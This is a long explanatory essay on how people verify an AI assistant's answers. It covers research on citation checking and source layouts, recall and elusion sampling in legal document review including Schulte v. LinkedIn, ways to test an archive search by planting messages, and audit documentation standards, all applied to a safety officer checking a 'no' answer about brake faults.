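When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% for people with no sources. Nobody opened a source in three-quarters of the cases where sources were available, so a little under half of the improvement seems to have come from those cases. That part may not be real, since the difference between 24.2% and 19.5% is small enough to be chance. The benefit of opening a source is also uncertain, because people chose whether to do so, and those who did may have been more careful anyway. Even people who opened a source chose the wrong one of two answers 63% of the time.

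Participants were also more confident in their final answers when the AI supplied sources, even if the AI was wrong. One wrote, "If Theta supplied sources for its answers, I felt the answers were more credible" (Theta was the researchers' name for the AI). The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so people who opened them usually found something that could correct a mistake. If the sources had been bad, people would still have felt more confident but would not have found those corrections.

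Other experiments have tested how bad sources affect trust. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot anything they liked. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some people got citations to relevant web pages, and others got pages picked at random from earlier participants' questions. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without, even when the citations were random, though they trusted relevant ones more. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. People used the mouse to check a citation on 193 of the 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a randomised experiment on a representative US sample, also found that links raised trust even when they were incorrect or invented.

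In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people who checked a citation trusted the answer less. But in *Human Trust in AI Search*, people who trusted AI search more also clicked more, though they spent less time evaluating the results. A click can therefore come from doubt or from curiosity about something the person already believes, and you can't tell which from a log of clicks.

Some readers notice bad citations more than others. In *Search Arena* (2025), people compared answers from two AI search tools and voted for one. They rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, with weights of 0.27 and 0.29 in the paper's statistical model. But *SciArena* (2025), which collected votes on answers about scientific literature, found a clear preference for citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), people judging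 answers to research questions preferred fewer citations overall and marked down answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. People with research questions may be more used to reading references. Similarly, a row of links to workshop logs might impress the officer more easily than a fleet engineer.

### Four ways to lay out sources

If people don't open links, the obvious remedy is to make the sources more visible. In *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) compared four layouts in an experiment with 372 people. Each person questioned a chatbot that searched the web, then wrote a short essay on a policy question such as universal health care. They had to cite at least four sources. Every layout offered the same title, website name and snippet for each source, but in a different place.

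| Layout | Where the source details appear | Source cards hovered over | Time reading full sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | Behind a button above the answer | 5.5 | 69 seconds |
| Hover card | In a pop-up when the mouse is over a citation | 6.2 | 23 seconds |
| Footer | In full below the answer | 26.0 | 41 seconds |
| Sidebar | Beside the sentence that cites them | 33.1 | 52 seconds |

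All four groups spent little time on full sources in a session that typically lasted 23 minutes. People read them the most with the layout that hid the details and the least with the one that showed a snippet on demand, probably because they learned enough from the snippet. If a designer shows the decisive passage on the screen, people have less reason to open the document, and a team that counts clicks will think the new layout has failed.

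The layout did not significantly affect how much people trusted the system. Its effect on the essays, which a language model scored for critical thinking, depended on how many citations the chatbot had produced. Essays written with the sidebar scored lower than those written with the collapsible list when there were few citations, and higher when there were many. Based on the published coefficients, the crossover was at roughly 20 citations, and the average session had about 26. This may be because a column of sources distracts people who have few to keep track of and saves effort for people who have many.

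That result is suggestive at best for the officer's task. The researchers didn't control the number of citations, which depended partly on what people asked. Writing a good essay is also different from catching an error, and none of the essay writers had to decide whether the chatbot had misread a source.

### Colour-coded quotations

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, tried to direct attention to the quotations that most needed checking. They asked 26 professionals, including journalists, film-makers and story consultants, to develop scripts about climate change with an AI that quoted from 162 documents. In one version, the quotations were plain text with numbered citations. In the other, software compared each quotation with its source and underlined it in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial match or red for a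 weak one. Clicking the underlined words opened the document at the right place.

People hovered over citations 21.4 times on average with the colours, compared with 3.5 times without. They hovered over each yellow or red quotation about four times as often as each green one. The software marked 84 of the AI's 1,340 quotations yellow or red, and the researchers confirmed that 79 of these were wrong, including 37 that the AI had invented. They did not review the green ones, so nobody knows how many of those were wrong.

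The hovering did not lead to much more reading. People opened 2.6 documents on average with the colours and 1.8 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a group of 26. Their trust in the system rose from 4.6 to 5.1 out of 7.

A green underline means only that the quoted words are in the document. Suppose the assistant describes the 6 February service as routine and quotes the mechanic's "still soft" note in full. The software would mark the quotation green because it is exact, even though the note counts against the claim. An officer who has learned that green means safe may then skip the passage that would have changed the answer.

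### Why more trust is not better judgment

The experiment measured trust and attention but not the accuracy of what people accepted, so we can't tell whether the colours made those professionals better at keeping false quotations out of their scripts or just more comfortable. Designers often lack accuracy data too, because surveying people about trust is easier than finding out who was right.

User satisfaction and success at catching errors can favour different designs. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people were most confident, and rated the AI's justification highest, when they had both an explanation and sources. They were best at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had sources alone.

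A layout can increase losses even when it makes the officer's decisions more accurate overall. Suppose an assistant gives the officer 100 answers, of which 90 are right. With a plain layout, the officer accepts 80 of the right answers and 5 of the 10 wrong ones, making 85 correct decisions. With a more reassuring layout, the officer trusts the assistant more and accepts everything, making 90 correct decisions but catching none of the errors. If a wrongly accepted answer costs $20,000 and a wrongly rejected one costs $500, as in the earlier example of a signed statement, the loss rises from $105,000 to $200,000. The company has to measure acceptance separately for right and wrong answers to detect this.

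### When people check in the wrong place

Some people check a chatbot's answers often. *The Decision to Verify* gave 199 people six questions and a chatbot that was wrong about half the time, and let them use any other source. A browser extension logged the pages they visited. For every question, 82 participants consulted ordinary websites, while 63 never did. Checking varied with the person, especially with their general trust in chatbots, and not with the question or whether the chatbot was right.

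The accuracy results are awkward for anyone who hopes that people will fall back on original sources. People who consulted more AI tools, such as another chatbot or an AI search summary, gave more right answers, but those who visited more ordinary websites did not.

People who generally consulted more AI tools were more accurate overall, but this doesn't show that a second AI corrects the first one's mistakes. A given person was no more accurate on the questions where they consulted more tools than usual, so the people who consulted more may just have been better at this kind of task. The link with accuracy was also clear only when the chatbot had been right in the first place. When it was wrong, which is when a check matters, consulting other AI tools made no significant difference.

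The questions were also unusually hard to answer by web search. The researchers based most of them on facts that websites disagree about, and took the wrong options from misleading search results. For an ordinary question, a few websites might have been enough. Hardly anyone looked at the sources the chatbot cited. Its answers always included working links, but those links made up only 1% of the ordinary web pages people visited. People who doubted the answer started a new search instead, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether reading the cited source helps.

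A new search can make people more likely to believe a false story. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tested this with news articles in five experiments, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (*Nature*, published online December 2023). Searching online to evaluate a false or misleading article made people 18–22% more likely to rate it as true, according to the summary in *The Decision to Verify*. The effect was concentrated among people whose search engine returned low-quality results. Few reliable outlets cover an obscure false story, so a search for it can return mostly sites that repeat it. People who searched for the article's headline or web address were more likely to get unreliable results, because sites that repeat a story tend to share its wording.

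The officer could run into the same problem when searching the company's archive. Someone who doubts the claim that van 12 had "routine brake services" and searches for that phrase will find the log entries that use it, which all seem to confirm the answer. The search will miss the messages in which the mechanic wrote "still soft" and the driver wrote "pedal". The assistant can help by putting the passage it relied on next to the claim, so that a doubtful officer reads the evidence first, and by suggesting search terms that don't come from its own answer.

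### What people see first

Most products show the answer at the top and the evidence below. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the order changes. They showed 278 people four products from Amazon: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. Everyone read the seller's description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four reviews, or the reviews followed by the summary. The summary and the reviews could each be positive or negative, so they sometimes conflicted. People rated the product on a five-point scale after each step.

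The summary moved people's attitudes by about 0.9 points when it came first and 0.4 points when it came second. The reviews had about the same influence in either position, and when the summary and reviews conflicted, people moved further towards the reviews. Negative summaries accounted for most of the order effect. The model's estimates imply that a negative summary shown first lowered ratings by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised them by only 0.3. People had just read a seller's description, which may have left their opinions more room to fall than to rise.

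People also misjudged what had influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in 27–28%. Warning them to be sceptical of AI might not help much, because they already said they preferred the reviews.

This is somewhat reassuring for designers who want to keep the answer on top, since the reviews could still correct a first impression from the summary. But the experiment showed everyone all four reviews. On a real page, the people most swayed by the summary may be the ones who don't go on to read the reviews.

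The order of results still influences readers when an assistant leaves out the written answer, because ranking is also a judgment. When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, a computer searches a database and returns a list of the closest candidates, and an examiner compares each one with the print. In *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) slipped 3,680 such lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners and varied the position of the true match. Each list had 15 candidates, for a total of 55,200 comparisons.

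The true match's position on the computer's list affected how often examiners wrongly ruled it out or called it inconclusive. When they identified the wrong person, they were more likely to pick a candidate near the top, even when the true match was further down the same list. The list did not mark any candidate as the match. The examiners were experts doing their usual work, and presumably they had learned that the computer tends to put the right print near the top. That expectation is reasonable, but it misleads them when the computer's ranking is wrong.

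The same would apply to an officer reading 212 messages in order of relevance. If the assistant ranked the newsletter about brake-pad prices first and the mechanic's note 140th, the officer would reach the note late, tired and half convinced that there was nothing to find. The same system produced both the ranking and the "no", so if one is wrong, the other may well be wrong too.

### Why a long unsorted list fails too

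Shuffling the messages would remove the influence of the ranking, but it would also make an important message harder to find. If one of the 212 matters, an officer who stops after reading 40 in random order has a 19% chance of having seen it. Random order also separates messages that make sense only together.

Long before AI, some parties to lawsuits answered requests for documents with roomfuls of unsorted boxes. Rule 34(b)(2)(E) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure now requires a party to produce documents either as it keeps them in the usual course of business or organised and labelled to match the categories in the request, unless the parties agree or the court orders otherwise. The rule-makers added this requirement in 1980, noting complaints that parties deliberately mixed critical documents with others to hide their significance. An assistant has no such motive, but unsorted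 evidence from it is just as hard to use.

Under the rule, if a request for electronic material doesn't specify a form, the party must also produce the material in the form in which it ordinarily keeps it, or in a reasonably usable one. Under the committee's 2006 note, a party whose files are searchable shouldn't hand them over in a form that makes them impossible or significantly harder to search. By this standard, an assistant that returned the 212 messages as pictures of text, or pasted them together without dates and senders, would have failed to produce them properly.

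Each of the rule's two arrangements would help the officer in a different way. If messages stay as the company keeps them, in their threads and in date order, the officer would read the January service entry, the mechanic's note and the dispatcher's warning about new drivers one after another. None of these messages mentions a known fault, but read in sequence they strongly suggest one. Ranking the messages by relevance could scatter them across the list.

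Sorting by category would put messages under headings such as "repeated repairs", "drivers' complaints" and "vans taken off the road". This arrangement is faster to use, and an officer with half an hour could start with the most worrying heading. But the assistant has to choose a heading for each message, and if it misread the mechanic's note as a record of routine servicing when writing the answer, it will probably file the note under "routine servicing" too. The officer can reduce this risk by choosing the headings before the assistant sorts anything and by reading a few messages under the least worrying one.

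### Layouts worth trying, and how to test them

No experiment has tested these layouts on a task like the officer's, where the question is whether an archive contains something and the answer is "no". The existing evidence is enough to choose which layouts to try. The company can test each one by planting some wrong answers or revealing messages whose correct interpretation it already knows.

| Layout | Why it might fail | Test |
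|---|---|---|
| The key passage, open beside each claim | People may accept any passage on the right subject | Plant wrong answers next to passages that don't settle the point, and compare the errors caught with those caught using ordinary links |
| The messages first, and the answer only after the officer records a provisional view | It takes longer, and people may cling to a wrong first view | Randomly reverse the order, and count changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong |
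| Messages grouped by van, in date order | The assistant may misfile a message | Plant a telling message at different positions, sometimes in the wrong group, and see how often people find it |
| Colours showing whether a quotation is exact | People may skip exact quotations that the answer misreads | Plant exact quotations with wrong interpretations, and compare errors caught with the colours on and off |
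| A sidebar of sources | It may distract when there are few sources | Test it separately with about 5 sources and about 30 |

When the answer is "no", the assistant should put the near misses and the list of queries above it. An officer who reads "still soft" before reading "no" can react to the mechanic's words before learning how the assistant interpreted them.

These tests should take place during ordinary work, because people check more when somebody is watching. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT, and they clicked on sources 63.8% of the time. The rate was 25.8% in the online experiment and 1% in Pew's browsing records. A company that watches its officers try a new layout in a meeting room will probably see them read far more than they would on a busy afternoon.

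The tests also need enough planted cases. Suppose officers find a telling message 90% of the time when it is near the top of the list and 70% of the time when it is near the bottom. The company would need about 62 trials in each position to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, and more if the same few officers do them all. A small company might take a year to collect that many, but it can learn something sooner by measuring how long each officer spends on each message. If officers spend thirty seconds on each of the first twenty messages and two seconds on each of the rest, they are likely to miss a telling message near the bottom, and the company can shorten or regroup the list without waiting for the full result.

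## Finding out what the search missed

A better layout can help the officer notice a telling message among the 212 that the search returned, but not among the other 39,788 in the archive. Checking citations can't help with those either, because the assistant can cite only what it found. Missed messages matter little if the answer is "yes", because one message from February settles the question. But a "no" is a claim about every message in the archive, so a single missed message can make it false.

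Lawyers have the same problem. In a US civil lawsuit, each side can request relevant documents, a process called discovery. The side holding the files searches them and hands over what it finds. Its opponent can't look through the rest and has to trust the search. Nobody reads every file when there are millions, so lawyers have developed ways to estimate how much a search missed.

### Recall, precision and elusion

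A document review splits a collection into documents the search found and documents it set aside, often called the discard pile. Some documents are in the wrong place. A miss is a relevant document in the discard pile, and a false alarm is an irrelevant one among those found. Three measures follow:

Recall = relevant documents found ÷ (relevant documents found + misses)

Precision = relevant documents found ÷ (relevant documents found + false alarms)

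Elusion rate = misses ÷ all documents set aside

The officer needs to know recall, the share of all relevant messages that the search found. Precision shows how much of the officer's reading is wasted. The elusion rate, the share of discarded messages that are relevant, is the easiest of the three to estimate. Somebody reads a random sample of the discarded messages and counts the relevant ones. Multiplying the rate by the total number of discarded messages gives an estimate of how many relevant messages the search missed, which goes into the formula for recall.

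ACEDS, an association for discovery specialists, gives an example in *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*. TAR is technology-assisted review, in which software predicts which documents are relevant. In a collection of 150,000 documents, lawyers have read the 50,000 that the software ranked highest, but not the other 100,000. They found 4,000 relevant documents among those they read.

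The lawyers first set 75% as the lowest recall they would accept. Since 4,000 is 75% of 5,333, the search can miss at most about 1,333 relevant documents, which is an elusion rate of 1.33%. If no more than seven documents in a sample of 1,078 are relevant, the lawyers can be 95% confident that the elusion rate is below 1.33%.

They find three, which is 0.28% of the sample. Another random sample might have contained one or six, so the 95% range for the elusion rate is 0.06% to 0.81%.

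| | If elusion is 0.06% | If elusion is 0.81% |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among 100,000 | 60 | 810 |
| Recall | 4,000 ÷ 4,060 = 99% | 4,000 ÷ 4,810 = 83% |

The review passes because even the worse figure is above 75%. The "95%" describes only how far random sampling could have distorted the estimate, so a lawyer can be 95% confident that a review was very poor.

### How a low elusion rate can hide poor recall

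The same article shows why a search shouldn't be judged by its elusion rate alone. It describes two reviews, in each of which lawyers sample 383 of the 100,000 documents set aside and find five relevant ones.

| | Relevant documents are common | Relevant documents are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found | 30,000 | 4,000 |
| Elusion rate | 0.4% to 3% | 0.4% to 3% |
| Misses | 400 to 3,000 | 400 to 3,000 |
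| Recall | 91% to 99% | 57% to 91% |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana seems to have made this mistake in 2013, in lawsuits over Biomet's hip implants. According to its order, keyword searches cut 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million. Sampling indicated that between 0.55% and 1.33% of the excluded documents were relevant, and the judge concluded that searching them would turn up only "a comparatively modest number" more.

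The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)*, a 2023 guide to checking document reviews, multiplies those percentages by 15.6 million documents to get between 85,800 and 207,480 missed relevant documents. The whole collection held only about 267,150 to 481,650 relevant documents, so the keywords missed about 39% of them, using the middle of each range. Morgan Lewis (2013), a law firm, criticised the ruling at the time for relying on precision instead of recall.

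The guide recommends comparing the number of relevant documents a keyword search keeps with the number it excludes. It suggests that a search should usually keep at least ten for each one it excludes, which corresponds to a recall of 91%. On the same middle estimates, Biomet's search kept about one and a half relevant documents for each one it excluded.

The officer's case is more extreme. If the archive contains one telling message and the search missed it, the elusion rate is 1 in 39,788, or 0.0025%, and recall is zero. A random sample of 1,078 messages would take about ten hours to read and have a 2.7% chance of including that message. If the officer found nothing in the sample, the archive could still hold about 110 telling messages. The Future Society/IEEE guide says that when relevant documents are extremely rare, any sample small enough to review may be uninformative, and people need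 other evidence that the search worked. Random sampling is much better suited to a request such as "find every brake repair last year", which has hundreds of right answers.

### Errors outside the discard pile

An elusion sample also misses every mistake that people or software made about documents they read. In a common kind of review, software ranks the documents, people read the highest-ranked ones and mark each as relevant or not, and the software learns from their marks. The review stops when few relevant documents are turning up. A relevant document can therefore be lost because nobody read it or because somebody read it and wrongly rejected it.

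ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by the discovery consultant Douglas Forrest, gives a hypothetical example with five million documents:

| | Marked relevant | Marked irrelevant | Never read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Sample | 500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Relevant in the sample | 450 | 200 | 40 |
| Estimated relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

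Someone who sampled only the unread documents would assume that every mark was right and estimate recall at 76% (250,000 ÷ 330,000). Sampling all three groups gives 37% (225,000 ÷ 605,000).

Forrest advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks, and chose reviewers who wrongly rejected very many documents. But the same problem occurs in real reviews. Forrest cites a 2024 comparison by O'Halloran, Grossman and colleagues in which, in five instances, the recall estimate based on elusion was 16 to 36 percentage points higher than the estimate from a fuller sample. In the worst instance, the estimates were 91% and 55%.

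The law firm Redgrave found a similar gap in June 2026. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* describes the firm's two reviews of 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. In one, 24 people marked documents and software learned from their marks. A sample of the documents the software discarded contained nothing relevant, so the software reported 100% recall. An expert then judged a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the review had classified each document, and put recall at 64%. The other review used a generative AI tool, Relativity aiR, and found 88% of the relevant documents.

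Judges in two large US cases, one over sexual assaults by Uber drivers and the other over insulin prices, have rejected plans to sample only the documents the search had discarded. The judge in the insulin case was concerned about "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations".

The search returned the mechanic's note about van 12, but the model discarded it as routine, so a sample of messages the search never returned could not reveal the mistake. The officer also has to sample the returned messages that the assistant didn't use. Whoever judges the sample should not know which group each message came from, because people tend to overlook relevant messages when they expect to find none.

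Losses also compound from step to step, as they do inside an assistant. In Forrest's example, keywords find 50% of the relevant documents and software recognises 70% of those, so the process finds only 35%. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) recommends using one sample drawn from the full collection to check a review that combines methods. Three of its five authors work at Relativity, which sells the tool in the Redgrave study, so plaintiffs aren't the only ones calling for this kind of check.

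### *Schulte v. LinkedIn*

In the summer of 2026, a federal court in California had to decide whether the side that can't see the files may demand these figures. Subscribers to LinkedIn Premium had sued the company in 2022, alleging that it monopolised professional social networking and overcharged them. In discovery, LinkedIn planned to run 25 search strings over the files of 19 employees, then use Relativity aiR to decide which results were relevant. The tool uses a large language model to compare each document with written instructions. It returns a recommendation, a rationale and citations to the text, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*.

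LinkedIn disclosed the search strings and the tool on 15 May. The strings had left 204,444 documents for the tool to classify. After the plaintiffs asked for more detail on 23 May, LinkedIn added that it had used no training examples, that the tool would make the final decisions, and that people would check samples from each category the tool assigned.

The plaintiffs wanted the court to forbid the search strings and make LinkedIn run the tool over all of the 19 employees' files. They also wanted LinkedIn to disclose its elusion estimates, its document error rate and the number of people checking the tool's work. They did not object to a language model making the final decisions. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused every request in an order signed on 30 June 2026 and filed the next day. In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026) calls it the first federal ruling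 to accept generative AI in that role. Peck, a retired judge, wrote the first opinion approving technology-assisted review in 2012.

Beeler found that the plaintiffs had never shown that any of the 25 search strings was too narrow, and had raised no concern when LinkedIn disclosed them. Two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, so running the tool over everything would have meant processing several terabytes. Beeler told the parties to discuss the strings within 21 days and let the plaintiffs come back if the parties couldn't agree on specific changes. The order cited *Biomet* for the principle that a party may narrow its files with keywords first.

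Beeler treated the request for error rates as "discovery on discovery", an inquiry into how the other side searched. Courts disfavour such inquiries and require evidence of a specific deficiency. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) quotes the order's two reasons for refusing. First, the parties' earlier agreement required LinkedIn only to disclose that it would use technology-assisted review, which it had done. Second, the only deficiency the plaintiffs identified was the figure of 204,444, and "the number of documents in the target population alone" did not justify the inquiry.

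Good arguments support the ruling. Toal, Chepiga and Gotler's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) cites the settled rule that the side holding the files is usually best placed to decide how to search them. Without some threshold, every lawsuit could lead to a second one about the search. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) argues that even with AI, collecting and storing the data is still expensive and, for some devices, intrudes on people's private lives. A side may also want to keep its process private because its instructions to the tool can show how its lawyers see the case. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) adds that a language model is just another predictive engine in a familiar process and needs no special rules.

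These arguments are much stronger against processing terabytes of files than against disclosing an error rate. LinkedIn was already having people check samples from each category. If the sample of documents marked irrelevant was random, calculating an elusion rate from it would take one division, and the result would reveal almost nothing about the lawyers' strategy.

Under the ruling, as ComplexDiscovery points out, the plaintiffs must show a gap before they can ask for elusion to be measured, yet only the side with the files can measure it. Sometimes they can show one, and Forrest suggests looking for unexplained gaps in the dates, emails that mention a missing attachment, people in the threads whose files nobody searched, and documents that a third party has but the producing side didn't hand over. All these clues depend on other evidence having turned up, so if the search missed a whole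 conversation that nobody mentioned elsewhere, the plaintiffs would have nothing to point to.

Before the ruling, Cameron raised a more basic objection in *Legalweek’s GenAI mock courtroom may be the warning nobody heeded*. Independent researchers ran blind tests of earlier review software before courts accepted it, and Cameron knew of no equivalent for generative AI. The Redgrave study has since provided some favourable evidence, but it used only one collection, of opioid documents, and a tool's recall may differ on LinkedIn's documents. Cameron also argues that recall and precision don't measure whether an AI interprets documents correctly when it summarises them.

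Even if the plaintiffs had won on the error rates, an elusion rate for the tool would have covered only the 204,444 documents it classified, not those the search strings had already removed.

Other litigants do get such figures. In the Uber case, the same federal district court had required disclosure of recall in 2024. A week after the LinkedIn ruling, another magistrate judge there approved the parties' agreement in *James v. Cerebras*. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports that the agreement requires logs of changes to the AI's prompts, sampling of the discard pile at 95% confidence and an elusion rate of no more than 3%. Minerva26's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026) concludes that anyone who wants this information should bargain for it at the start of a case.

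They should also negotiate a minimum recall, because a 3% limit can still allow low recall. In the ACEDS example, with 4,000 relevant documents found and 100,000 documents set aside, the limit would allow 3,000 misses and a recall of 57%.

The LinkedIn order is a poor model for an organisation checking its own assistant, although it was a reasonable reading of what those parties had agreed. It also doesn't bind other courts. The delivery company owns the archive and faces no opposing party, so it has little reason to withhold error rates from its own safety officer. If it buys the assistant from a vendor, the contract should give it access to the search results and test figures, as Minerva26 advises.

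### Testing an assistant's search

The officer can begin with messages that the search retrieved but the assistant didn't show. If the assistant displayed three near misses from the result set, the officer would find the mechanic's note by reading the other 209. If the result set had several thousand messages, the officer could read a random sample. The officer can also raise the retrieval limit and read the next hundred messages in the ranking, since a message ranked just below the limit is more likely to matter than one chosen at random from the archive. These methods won't help much with the driver's message about the pedal, which a keyword search would rank near the bottom.

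A different query could find what the search missed. The officer might ask a driver how people in the yard describe bad brakes, then search for "pedal", "spongy" and "won't stop". The officer can also take words from messages already found, such as "bled" and "soft" from the mechanic's note. Some searches should not describe the fault at all, such as a search for everything written about van 12 in February or everything the mechanic sent that month. Forrest's clues also work here. If a message says "see the photo I put in the group chat", the officer knows there is a group chat to search.

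The number of new relevant messages each rerun finds helps show whether the search is finished. If the fifth query is still finding them, it isn't. If the last three queries found nothing new, that is a good sign, but they may all have missed the same material, such as voice notes that no text search can reach. Repeating the original request word for word is an easy extra test. Cameron notes that the same prompt can produce materially different results an hour later. If a "no" becomes a "yes" on the second attempt, the first answer was unreliable.

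Planting known items tests the whole process, from the query to the written answer. The officer could ask drivers and mechanics to write 20 messages that would show knowledge of a fault. The officer should then test each one separately, adding it to a copy of the archive and asking the assistant the same question. Any one message is enough to change the answer to "yes", so adding all 20 at once would make the test too easy. The test needs a copy because invented messages in the real archive could end up as evidence.

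Suppose the assistant finds 16 of the 20. Its estimated recall is 80%, with a 95% range of about 56% to 94%. Using this 20% miss rate in place of the 27% assumed earlier lowers the chance that a "no" is wrong from about 10% to about 8%:

Chance that "no" is wrong = (0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

Over the full range for recall, the chance that a "no" is wrong runs from about 2.5% to 16%. At 8%, with the costs assumed earlier, accepting the "no" and signing a statement without checking further would cost an average of $1,600.

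The test's reliability depends on the planted messages. If the officer writes them all and uses the words "brake fault" in each, the assistant will find every one, but the test won't show whether it can find messages worded differently. Real messages are better where the company has them. If the company investigated a steering fault two years ago and knows which messages mentioned it, the officer can ask the assistant whether staff knew about that fault and count how many of those messages the assistant finds.

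### Estimating what is missing on the open web

Two web searches can provide a rough estimate of what both missed, based on how many results they share. This helps because nobody has a full list of the web, so there is no set of rejected pages to sample and no copy to add test pages to. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish there are, by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many of the next catch have marks.

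Say the officer wants every public complaint about the brake part fitted to van 12. One search finds 40 relevant pages and another finds 30, with 20 pages in both. The second search found 20 of the first search's 40 pages, which suggests that it finds about half of what exists. If its 30 pages are half the total, there are about 60:

Estimated total = (40 × 30) ÷ 20 = 60

The officer's two searches found 50 different pages (40 + 30 − 20), so about 10 are missing and the combined recall is about 83%. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the total between 50 and about 70.

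The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that a page found by one is no more likely than any other relevant page to be found by the other. Web searches usually break this assumption, because both searches find prominent pages easily and tend to miss obscure ones. Suppose there are 100 relevant pages, half prominent and half obscure, and two searches each find 70% of the prominent pages and 10% of the obscure ones. Each search finds 40 pages, and about 25 of those appear in both, so together they find 55. The formula estimates a total of 64, so the officer would think that only 9 pages were missing when 45 were.

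The estimate can also be too high. A search in English and a search in German may share very few pages because they cover different ground. Counting copies of one news story as separate pages has the same effect. But two searches by the same assistant, with similar wording and the same search engine, will nearly always overlap too much, which makes the estimate too low. The officer should use a different engine and different words for the second search, and treat the estimate as a minimum.

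If both searches find nothing, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no estimate. The officer can still test the searches on complaints known to exist, perhaps by asking a mechanics' forum for links to a few. If neither search finds those pages, their empty results are very weak evidence that no other complaints exist.

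## Recording provenance and discarded alternatives

The officer needs to know which words the assistant searched for and where it looked in order to rerun the search with better words. A regulator may also ask in two years why the company said that nobody knew about the brakes. By then the officer may have left and the vendor may have retired the model, so somebody who had no part in the search would have to work out from the file how the assistant arrived at "no". Financial auditors have long had to keep files that make this possible.

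### What an audit file must contain

*AS 1215*, a Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard, sets out what auditors of US public companies must include in their files. Under paragraph .06A, a file must allow "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand the procedures, evidence and conclusions, and to tell who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. An experienced auditor is someone who understands auditing reasonably well and has studied the company's industry. The equivalent reader for the brake search would be a safety officer from another delivery company.

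Paragraph .08 requires the file to include information about significant findings that is "inconsistent with or contradicts the auditor's final conclusions", along with what the auditor did about it. Under paragraph .12, a team member who disagrees with the final conclusion should record the disagreement.

The version in force in early December 2026 applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2024. The quotations here come from an amended version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, a date the PCAOB set when it postponed a group of quality-control rules. The main requirements are much older. The rule on contradictory information dates from 2004, and the board described the experienced-auditor test as an existing rule in 2024.

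The PCAOB explained its reasons in an appendix to the 2004 text of *AS 1215*. If an auditor has no record of a procedure, people will doubt that it happened. The board's first draft went further, borrowing a presumption from California law that undocumented work had not been done unless the auditor could show otherwise. The board dropped the presumption after auditors objected. But an auditor without a record must still produce persuasive evidence that the work was done, and under paragraph .09 "oral explanation alone" isn't enough.

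The board also chose not to require auditors to record every conversation or interim conclusion, because early conclusions often rest on incomplete information. Auditors may leave out information that seemed to contradict their final conclusion if they resolved the contradiction by obtaining complete and correct information.

That last exception would be risky for an assistant. The mechanic's note, "still soft", seems to contradict the "no". The assistant resolved the contradiction by deciding, without any new information, that the note described a routine service. An auditor couldn't use the exception that way, but a model instructed to omit "resolved" contradictions might. A safer rule is that the assistant may drop a contradictory item only if another document settles the matter. For example, it could drop a complaint that "the brakes have gone completely" if the driver's next message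 showed that the complaint was about a bicycle.

### Checking that a document arrived unchanged

Companies often receive documents from outsiders, such as bank statements and customers' purchase orders, and pass them to their auditors in electronic form. A company could alter a document before passing it on. The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) addressed this risk by adding paragraph .10A to AS 1105, the standard on audit evidence. The paragraph applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so for calendar-year companies it first applies to the audit of fiscal year 2026.

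The paragraph requires the auditor to understand where the company got the information and how the company received, stored and processed it, including any changes it made. The auditor must also either test the information "to determine whether it has been modified by the company" or test the company's controls over it. For example, an auditor could compare a purchase order in the company's system with the one the customer sent, or an interest rate in the company's records with the US Treasury's figure.

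Some changes to information do no harm, such as the PCAOB's example of converting a date from the European format to the American one. Others, such as deleting records or altering an amount, make the information less reliable.

The PCAOB wrote these amendments for data analysis in general, not for AI, so they apply to an assistant only by analogy. But like the company, an assistant handles a document between the source and the person who relies on it. It probably has no motive to falsify a message, but it might drop an attachment, cut off a thread or misread a scanned page.

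An assistant can safely convert a date only if it knows the original format. A driver's complaint dated 03/02 is from 3 February in the European format and 2 March in the American one. If the assistant misread the date, it would put the complaint on the wrong side of the officer's 1 March cutoff, and the search would miss it.

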